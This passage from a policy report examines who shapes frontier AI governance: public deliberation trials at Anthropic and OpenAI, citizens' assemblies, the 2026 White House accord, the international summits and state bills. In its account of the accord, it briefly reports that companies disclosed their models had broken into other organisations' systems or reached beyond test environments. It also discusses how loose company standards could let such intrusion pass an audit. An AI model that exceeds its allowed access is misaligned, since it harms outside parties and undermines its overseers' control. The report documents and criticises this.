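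Access to information also mattered. Outsiders could find out about LinkedIn's targeting options because LinkedIn had to show them to its advertisers. For less visible problems, the Act requires the largest platforms to keep public archives of adverts and to give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can't test every feature of every platform, so a well-documented complaint saves it work. Preparing a complaint still takes paid staff, though far fewer than attending a standards committee for several years.

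The AI Act meets these conditions only in part. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which is useful for a hiring tool that one country's officials can inspect. For general-purpose models, only companies that build their own systems on those models have an explicit right to complain to the AI Office. Others can write to the Office, but it has no stated duty to assess what they send. The Act also lets officials, but not outside researchers, demand a developer's technical documentation. A rights group that suspects a frontier developer of skipping a safety test would therefore have to prove it using the model's public behaviour, what the developer chose to publish or information from a whistleblower.

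## Trials in which members of the public deliberate on AI

Standards committees and formal complaints favour organisations that can pay staff to follow the work. To hear from other people, an organiser can choose participants, teach them about a question and ask what they would do. Developers, universities and nonprofits have tried this on questions about AI since 2023. Their trials are good evidence of what people without technical training can contribute, but weaker evidence of what companies and governments do with it.

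### How organisers build a trial

Organisers recruit participants by lot, by quota or by a mix of the two. A lottery alone can leave small minorities unrepresented. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of the population, a random draw of 11 people has a 57 per cent chance of including none of its members, and a draw of 40 has a 13 per cent chance. Quotas prevent this, but only for the characteristics the organiser thought to include.

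The participants then learn about the subject, which can shift their opinions in either direction. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, reviews about 30 studies, mostly British. In one survey, people who had degrees and felt better informed about technology were less likely to see facial recognition and targeted advertising as beneficial. But in a National Health Service dialogue on health data, participants saw more benefits in AI research as they discussed examples.

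In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen people hear evidence, argue and draft proposals together. Online platforms such as Polis let hundreds of people write short statements and vote on one another's, and software then identifies the statements with broad support. These platforms are cheaper and reach more people, but participants don't have to answer objections, so the process is only partly deliberative.

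Finally, someone has to decide what to do with the result. An organiser can promise to adopt it or to respond to it publicly, or can make no commitment.

### Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI

Groves and colleagues described participation in AI labs as piecemeal in 2023. That year, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried to train a language model on rules from the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) wrote that they believed it was the first model trained on principles that a group of people had supplied in this way.

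The trial built on Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model produces pairs of answers, an AI system picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and these choices shape how the model later behaves. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the judgements of paid raters, which developers otherwise rely on.

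Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter may have excluded many people, since only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

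The participants voted on Polis, starting from 21 example statements, seven of which came directly from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. They could agree, disagree or pass, and generally had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. A typical participant had therefore voted on at most about one in seven of those 275.

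The "irrelevant" statements included requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil. For example, the researchers removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of doing so. This was practical, but it meant the public could only ask for changes that this one training method could make.

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second group that did. The statements included in the constitution scored about 0.72 or higher.

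If 98 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 88 per cent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.69 and fails. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes, despite slightly less support overall. The smaller group could therefore block what the larger one wanted, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* oversimplifies when it objects that the trial amounted to a kind of majority rule. But the scoring protects only minorities that vote differently enough to form their own group. People with disabilities, for instance, might be spread across both groups and lose every vote on an issue that mattered mostly to them.

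Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 too, partly to reduce the risk that training would fail. They then merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

About half the concepts in the new constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Participants mostly agreed. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. Some of this consensus probably reflects how general the statements were, since few people will vote against a value like respect. Huang and colleagues acknowledge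 that they left the model to settle conflicts between principles, and that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

### Comparing the two models

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, using the same data, settings and number of training steps. The second model shows roughly what the first would have been like without the public's principles, which is a far better comparison than anyone can make for a law.

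| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from raters' choices (Elo points) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, from raters' choices (Elo points) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo ratings are scores based on head-to-head choices. A gap of 22 points means that raters would choose one model over the other about 53 per cent of the time. The paper labels this score as harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another, so it's unclear which model did better, but the difference is small either way.

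The public model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. In a test based on opinion surveys, it matched the views of every American political group slightly less well, by 2 or 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give political opinions more often. Yet when they asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

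These differences fit the two constitutions, but they don't show that the model followed any particular principle. The researchers had no direct measure of that, and *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on choosing and testing such principles, noted that nobody had yet investigated it. The comparison also measures the effect of the whole constitution, including the researchers' choices about what to remove and how to reword the rest, so a different team with the same votes could have trained a somewhat different model.

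When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research, to Claude's constitution. The earlier constitution discouraged discrimination but did not focus specifically on accessibility, so the change moved it in the direction participants wanted. They therefore had a small influence on a widely used model, though Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

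### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but said the results would not bind its decisions. Its own trials since then have been about the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI attributed some of the changes it announced that February to pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

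OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that August with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. OpenAI gave each person between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each, and asked them to rank the answers and explain their choices. It didn't ask them to comment on the Model Spec itself.

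This was more concrete than voting on whether an AI should be respectful, but OpenAI had chosen the prompts and generated the answers. Participants could say which answer they liked best but couldn't raise a subject that the prompts didn't cover.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Random rankings would have matched 50 per cent of the time if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair. Harder prompts would probably have produced less agreement, and the figure also depends on how that particular model interpreted the Model Spec. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

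OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether it increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the AI to pick up an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But no researcher could read a million people's replies this closely. OpenAI didn't check with the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

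OpenAI staff then decided which proposals to accept, weighing them against safety policy, changes already under way and risks that individual conversations don't reveal. OpenAI said it was less likely to change rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so participants had the best chance of changing the defaults that users and developers can already override.

OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), two secondary accounts, report the main decisions. One adopted change states explicitly that models may write political content for a broad audience, about any topic or politician, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them. This mostly clarified the old text, which already allowed general persuasive content on the same condition. Because of the risk of mass targeting, OpenAI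 rejected a popular request to allow political content tailored to particular audiences. Many participants wanted the company to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but deferred the change, pending more research and product work.

Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would soon be able to generate erotica (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026 the company shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI had the same survey results when it deferred the feature, announced it and dropped it, so those results can't explain why it changed course. The objectors may well have been right about the risks, but they were able to stop a feature that the survey's participants had no power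 to secure.

OpenAI still makes that choice under its procedure for changing the Model Spec. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published the same month, anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one of several regular inputs, and OpenAI says this feedback has led to many changes. It also says it is still investing in collective alignment.

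Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, describes how deliberative forums that Meta began with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab grew into an effort by several companies to ask people around the world how to design AI. Rose worked on governance at Meta and now works at IBM, so he knows these programmes first-hand and has some reason to favour them.

### Panels and assemblies outside the companies

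The People's Panel on AI took place alongside the first international AI summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments and the largest developers attended the summit, while the panel's eleven members of the public followed the AI Fringe, a set of events for a wider audience. They discussed what they heard and made recommendations. In Gaventa's terms, the summit was a mostly "closed" space, and the panel's organisers created a "claimed" space next to it.

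Jeni Tennison, who heads Connected by Data, the organisation behind the panel, wrote in the Deccan Herald in 2026 that Bletchley was the closest the summits had come to concrete commitments from governments, with requirements on technology companies. She attributed outside influence on the summit to the few civil-society organisations that had joined its roundtables, and thought their effect was visible in the chair's summary. She mentioned the panel's recommendations but did not claim that anyone had acted on them. An opinion article is not a full record, but she had good reason to mention any success the panel had.

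A larger assembly of 40 citizens met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they produced 20 proposals, alongside a survey of 734 residents. The report also sets out issues and objectives, which suggests that the citizens could discuss what the problems were as well as how to solve them. The organisers, a university AI centre and the University of Geneva, cannot pass laws, so the proposals will have influence only if an authority takes them up. Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in 2027, which gives its government an occasion to respond.

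Some parliamentarians want governments to commission such assemblies. On 16 December 2025, an Irish parliamentary committee on AI published an interim report with 85 recommendations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report* (2025). SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* lists a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology among them. The committee still had no assembly the following June, when it repeated the request in its second report. Its vice-chair, a member of Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, urged the government to act in the party's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

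University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommends the British government set up a permanent assembly on AI and society. The recommendation came from a meeting of stakeholders, not from randomly chosen citizens. Some American efforts are further along. Rose lists a civic assembly in Snohomish, panels in Utah and the Engaged California programme, all of which aim to feed public views into policy.

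### Narrow questions and distant decisions

The four trials with the fullest descriptions differ in how much participants could discuss and how close they were to a decision.

| Trial | Who set the question | What participants could change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Principles for an experimental model | That model's behaviour, and later one principle for Claude 3 |
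| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI, through prompts and sample answers | Proposals for the Model Spec, subject to internal review | Some wording, including on political content |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | The organisers, through the events members followed | Their own recommendations | Nothing directly: others had to adopt the recommendations |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | Two universities, within the broad subject of AI | Issues, objectives and proposals | Nothing directly: others had to adopt the proposals |

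The company trials put participants close to a decision but gave them a narrow question. The panel and the assembly could discuss AI more broadly, but no decision-maker had to adopt their conclusions. Testing whether the public can change the direction of frontier AI would require a trial with both a broad question and a decision-maker who has agreed to act on the answer.

The narrow questions also left out much of what the public asks for. Field Reid and colleagues found consistent demand for independent regulation with "teeth", ways to appeal AI decisions, and a meaningful say in decisions that affect people's lives. People also trusted private industry less than other groups to develop and regulate AI. In Anthropic's trial, the moderators' relevance rule would have excluded a proposal that a regulator approve each model before release. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their trial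 didn't cover a company's organisational or governance decisions, and that work like theirs could distract from such decisions.

A company also gives up little by adopting principles that half match its own and leave performance almost unchanged. Following the public's answer is harder when it costs the company money. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people whether it should delay a model until outside testers have finished, and 80 per cent say yes. If the delay would cost €200 million and the developer waits, the trial has probably influenced it. If it releases the model anyway, the participants had only access, not influence. None of the four trials asked its participants a question like this.

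OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content isn't quite such a case. Many participants wanted it allowed, but the company gave a reason for refusing that they had had little chance to consider. They ranked single answers to single prompts, while the danger comes from producing millions of tailored messages. A company that had promised to follow the rankings might have done real harm. This is a reason to brief participants on the trade-offs before asking for their views, and researchers at both companies recommend more deliberation.

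The organisers mainly reply that somebody has to start small. Huang and colleagues call their work highly imperfect and hope it "opens the door" to more experiments, and OpenAI describes its own as a first step. The reply has some support on method, because Huang and colleagues suggested showing people examples of a model's behaviour and including participants from more countries, and OpenAI did both in its trial two years later.

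There has been less progress on who decides. Rose admits that many early projects were "nice to have" and easily kept separate from the main decisions of companies and governments. He thinks this will change because public anxiety about AI has become a commercial and political risk. He would have the public set priorities and experts work out how to carry them out, so the public would take part mainly at the planning stage. He cites Taiwan as evidence that this can rebuild trust. Trust in government there rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 as officials introduced new digital tools for participation. Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and contained the first wave of Covid-19 unusually well, so the tools may explain only part of the rise.

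Before seeing any results, a developer could also let participants add their own questions and promise to publish a reasoned answer to each recommendation by a fixed date. It would keep its veto, but outsiders could see which recommendations it refused and judge its reasons, including where the public's preference conflicted with the company's interests.

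## Who took part in planning frontier AI measures in 2025 and 2026

None of those trials let the public decide whether governments should regulate frontier AI, or how strictly. In 2025 and 2026, presidents, diplomats and state legislators made such decisions at lunches, summits and committee hearings. Official documents and press reports show fairly well who was present while they planned each measure, but much less about who changed it.

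### Federal plans discussed with companies

Late in 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a small group in the Oval Office that President Trump needed to act against a patchwork of state AI laws. Trump soon signed an executive order targeting states that regulate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance*. The newspaper's anonymous sources credited Huang with prompting the order, though many technology executives had made the same complaint and Trump might have signed it anyway.

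In May 2026, the White House was preparing an order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models, without requiring licences. It put the order on hold after Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks objected, according to Semafor, which cited people familiar with the matter. This sequence is fairly strong evidence that the objectors influenced the decision. However, they appealed to officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who already favoured rapid AI development, so they may have tipped an internal argument that was already close. The industry was also divided, as OpenAI supported the order.

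By August, officials had drafted a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington on 4 August to review it. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the draft and would share the details only with selected companies. Outsiders therefore couldn't comment on it, and would struggle to check later whether a company had followed it.

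### The accord of 29 September

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI), which commits them to four layers of control over frontier models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

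Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had the week before at a state dinner for China's president, where he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support among the guests for a White House lunch. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text before the lunch. At most, little more than a week passed between the first conversation and the signatures.

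The table had 34 seats, including Trump's. *Chi si è seduto al tavolo di Trump con i boss dell'IA* (2026), an account of the seating plan by the Italian news agency AGI, names 33 people, 14 from the federal government and 19 from companies and investment firms. None represented a union, a university, a consumer body, a rights group or a state government. Voters had some representation through Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Johnson, who hold elected office, but Congress as a body had no part in the agreement.

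The Straits Times' *How seating at Trump’s AI luncheon reveals who has the President’s ear* noted that Musk and Huang sat on either side of Trump, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favours stricter regulation, sat far away. But seating is a poor guide to who wrote the text the guests discussed, because Zuckerberg had circulated it beforehand. Attendance didn't imply agreement either. The 19 business guests came from 17 companies and firms, of which six signed and the rest, including Microsoft and Amazon, didn't.

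No outside group is known to have changed any of the accord's wording, though indirect influence is possible. Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems or reached beyond test environments, which may explain the clause on models that hack. Outside auditing was already a familiar proposal, and advocates had tried to make it law in California. Zuckerberg may have borrowed ideas from people who were not invited, but a company that adopts a critic's idea can leave out the parts it dislikes, such as penalties.

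### From the lunch to December

The accord had no timetable and didn't settle what the controls had to achieve or who could serve as an auditor. After the lunch, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without naming any members, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The following week he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

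One of its members was Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Austin (2026) notes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the FTC was already investigating several of the signatories. Ferguson could use what the FTC learned to press for stronger controls, but Austin worries that he could also use the threat of enforcement to make companies follow the administration's wishes.

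Members of the task force met representatives of the six signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on. By 31 December, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies were to have minimum internal standards and would "aim to" have their board committees meet.

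The White House statement, as CNA reports it, mentions no other participants. The people who had agreed the plan were therefore also deciding how to implement it, and those decisions still mattered. For example, the companies promised controls to stop models from accessing technical systems "in unexpected ways", but if a company expects its model to search widely for weaknesses during a test, it could write a standard under which a good deal of intrusion counts as expected. An auditor who checks only whether the company follows its own standard would then find no violation.

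Two related plans gave outsiders no obvious way to take part. On the day of the lunch, Trump also signed an order telling his science adviser to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order doesn't specify whether the draft will be public. Only Congress can put the definition into law, so others could object to a later bill, but they would be responding to the administration's wording. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body they would fund to coordinate testing and incident reports. It is modeled on the financial industry's self-regulator, which answers to a federal agency, but Austin notes that the AI body would have no such supervisor.

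### Reasons for keeping the meetings small

Officials have mostly defended self-regulation rather than the choice of who was invited. Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump argued that restrictions could slow AI development and that companies understood they had to police themselves (Mint, *Why Trump's AI luncheon seating chart matters*). Zuckerberg called the industry accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept.

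There is good reason to negotiate a voluntary pledge with the companies, because only they can commit to measures such as hiring an auditor. But other people also have an interest in what the companies promise, especially when the president presents the pledge as an alternative to new rules. Arnold & Porter also warns that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

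A small group can also agree quickly, which matters if models are already breaking into other people's systems. But here the need for speed justifies a private first draft better than it justifies excluding everyone else until December. The first deadlines fell 93 days after the signing, leaving time for a 30-day comment period on the standards.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the August framework than for the accord, because publishing exactly how officials test for dangerous abilities might help a developer train a model to pass the tests, or give an attacker useful information. Trump published the accord itself on the day it was signed, and its general principles contain no such details.

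As with the Code of Practice, companies' technical knowledge is a reason to ask them which controls are feasible, but it doesn't explain why they were almost the only source of outside expertise. An academic or a nonprofit that tests models could have advised on what makes an auditor independent, where the companies have a conflict of interest.

### The AI summits

Civil-society groups had far more access to the international AI summits, and their access grew over time. The summits began at Bletchley in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) argues that these groups gained seats but not much power over the agenda.

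Few civil-society groups took part in the Bletchley summit. Paris had a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government, but their effect varied, and access to the main summit was restricted. Before its summit, India set up working groups and expert groups. It also accredited events run by outside organisations, put civil-society sessions on the main programme and admitted the general public. Hickok and colleagues held a side event at the India summit for more than 400 people.

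Even so, they found little connection between these discussions and the decisions governments made. Civil society groups were not allowed to attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. More than 90 countries signed the final declaration, which Hickok and colleagues criticise for neglecting human rights and having no way to track whether governments keep their voluntary commitments.

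They write that wider engagement helped bring equity, inclusivity and national sovereignty over AI into the discussions, which suggests that outsiders had some effect on the agenda. Civil society may have gained a little power over which subjects come up, though this is different from power over what governments commit to. India's government also had its own reasons to raise these subjects as the first host from the Global Majority (the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere in which most people live). A researcher would need India's plans from before the working groups met to separate the two explanations.

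Early participation is harder because the summits have no permanent secretariat, no multi-year agenda and no open procedure for choosing hosts. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only in New Delhi. A small charity can't raise money to influence an agenda when it doesn't know who will write it. Hickok and colleagues want governments, companies and civil society to discuss the same questions in the same sessions. Joint sessions would probably improve access, but governments could still negotiate the declaration elsewhere.

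### The UN's panel and the Geneva dialogue

The United Nations used a more open procedure to choose the 40 members of its Scientific Panel on AI. It published a call for applications and received more than 2,600. The secretary-general then proposed a list of members for the General Assembly to appoint. Members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay voting against it. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, and its opposition to the list makes the panel less likely to influence American policy.

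Anyone could apply to join the UN's AI panel through its open call, but this wasn't the same as public participation, because the panel needed experts and UN officials decided which of them to propose. The panel assesses evidence without recommending particular policies, so its members can more easily influence what governments believe about AI than what governments require of developers.

The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a week before governments and others met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, contrasted this with a G7 meeting in June, where heads of state sat down with technology executives. She hoped the panel would supply evidence and the dialogue would use it to guide policymakers.

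It is harder to establish how the organisers chose the dialogue's speakers. Finlay co-led a session on safe and trustworthy AI but doesn't explain in her article how she was selected. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, the nonprofit she runs, but it also has civil-society members, so her place could be classed as either civil-society or industry-linked.

### California, from a veto to a law

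Outsiders had more documented influence on state legislation, partly because nonprofits helped write some of it. In California, a bill's author is a legislator, but its "sponsors" are often outside organisations that propose or promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and Encode Justice, a youth group.

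The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Companies also influenced the bill. Anthropic sent a public letter asking for amendments, and in August 2024 Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He acknowledged that he was responding to Anthropic. The evidence of company influence is much stronger here than for most changes to the EU's Code of Practice, because Anthropic's request, the amendments and Wiener's explanation are all public.

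Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He asked three academics and policy experts for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly criticised the bill, so Newsom could expect at least one adviser to share some of his doubts.

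Their working group published a draft report on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April. It received more than 60 submissions, and the final report in June described changes made in response. The comments therefore plausibly influenced the report, by the same test as in Britain's copyright consultation. However, the report was only advisory and took no position on any particular bill.

The timing made the advice more useful, because people commented in April, before the main part of the law existed. That spring, Wiener's new bill, SB 53, mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July, after the final report had recommended greater transparency and incident reporting, Wiener added requirements that developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

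SB 53 also illustrates Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, so he had good reason to build on the advice of the governor's own experts. Newsom's influence on the bill began with his veto of SB 1047, exactly a year before he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

The nonprofits Encode, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. It became law without the independent audit requirement they had proposed, which legislators removed in September. Technology companies had often opposed such requirements. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. A year later, six companies promised in the White House accord to hire external auditors, though no law required them to.

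### New York and Illinois

The process behind New York's RAISE Act began openly and became more private. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and technology trade groups opposed it. The legislature passed it in June 2025, leaving Governor Kathy Hochul to decide whether to sign it.

New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year, and they negotiate the amendments with legislative leaders in private. Hochul signed RAISE on this basis in December 2025. The agreed changes brought it closer to California's SB 53. They removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The bill kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents,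 compared with 15 days in SB 53, and the changes also created an oversight office.

Anyone can compare the two versions of the bill, but the conversations that produced the second were private. Companies had lobbied for a weaker bill and also wanted similar rules across states, and the amendments fit both aims. Governor Hochul may have decided on the changes independently, especially since she could copy California's law. Researchers who studied only the hearings before June would miss the stage at which the governor had the most power over the text.

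Illinois legislators considered a frontier AI bill, SB 315. Before a committee hearing in Illinois, anyone can file an online "witness slip" supporting or opposing a bill. The slips record who took sides, including people who couldn't travel to the state capital, but they don't show who influenced the bill.

In the table, "outsiders" means people from neither the government concerned nor the companies that a measure covers.

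| Measure | Who set its terms | Who was consulted | When | What outsiders changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order on new models, shelved | White House officials | Executives and investors | May 2026, before signing | Nothing documented, apart from the part an investor played in halting it |
| Federal vetting framework | White House officials | Selected companies | August 2026, on a draft | Nothing documented |
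| White House accord | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials | Executives and investors | In the days before 29 September 2026 | Nothing documented |
| The accord's deadlines | The task force and six signatories | Nobody else on record | 3 December 2026 | Nothing documented |
| New Delhi declaration | Governments | Working groups, experts and civil-society sessions | Before and during February 2026 | Possibly some themes |
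| UN Scientific Panel | General Assembly and secretary-general | Applicants, through an open call | Before appointment in February 2026 | Chosen researchers wrote the assessment |
| Geneva dialogue | UN member states | Invited participants, including nonprofits | July 2026 | Some led sessions; effect unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Wiener and three nonprofits, within limits set by Newsom | Report commenters, companies and hearing witnesses | Spring to September 2025 | Nonprofits shaped the bill; commenters changed the advice behind it |
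| New York's RAISE Act | Bores and Gounardes, then Hochul | Researchers, advocates and companies | Before June 2025, then during private talks | Unclear, because the final bargaining was private |

### Pressure from employees

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. These employees are neither managers nor members of the general public. They may know about problems that regulators and campaign groups do not, and their employers depend on their work. But nobody chose them to speak for people outside the industry, and many own shares that could lose value if their company slowed down. Their warning deserves more weight when it goes against that financial interest, though their proposals may still overlook harms that people in other jobs would notice.

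Earlier letters had mixed results. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, and he vetoed it. In a June 2024 letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called for protection for people who raise concerns about risk. SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. Legislators had heard the same demand from others, so this protection can't be credited to the letter alone, but the employees had asked for something a legislature could grant without ordering a company to stop its work.

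The pace of development was harder to get onto the federal agenda. Austin recounts that shortly before the September lunch, Trump threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. None of the reported terms of the accord limits how quickly companies may develop models. This may be what Bachrach and Baratz call a nondecision, because the guests could discuss controls and auditors, but the president had already made it dangerous to propose a slowdown.

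### The evidence that closed meetings leave

Most of what is known about the accord's drafting comes from unnamed sources. Gold cited one source familiar with the matter and two who confirmed it, and Politico cited five. Some may be the same people, so there may be fewer than eight sources. Anyone close enough to know might also have a motive to credit or blame Zuckerberg. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

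A guest list is good evidence that no union representative attended a meeting, but not that officials ignored unions altogether, since an official could have phoned one the day before. It can also leave out how companies influenced a measure. Without notes of the talks between Zuckerberg, Huang and the White House, outsiders cannot tell which of them proposed the auditors, or whether anyone suggested penalties and was refused.

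Critics of closed meetings often have a stake in opening them. Hickok and colleagues organise events that bring governments and civil society together, Finlay leads an organisation that does similar work, and Austin was arguing for a more democratic system. Others can still check their claims about who attended, but their claims about influence need more care, because people left out of a decision are poorly placed to know what would have changed it.

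The contrast between Washington and California also partly reflects different record-keeping. California publishes each version of a bill and lists the organisations that supported or opposed it, so a nonprofit's successes and defeats can be traced. If the same nonprofit had persuaded a White House adviser to add a sentence to the accord, the public record would probably not show it. Publishing successive drafts of the accord, with a list of everyone who commented on them, would make the comparison fairer without requiring officials to invite anyone else.

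## How public and civil-society input on frontier AI is likely to work

Researchers have counted participation in health programmes, but nobody has counted who influenced developers' decisions to train or release frontier models. This section's account of how outsiders will affect those decisions is therefore a forecast. It is based on evidence up to early December 2026 and mostly concerns the United States and the EU.

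### Five decisions

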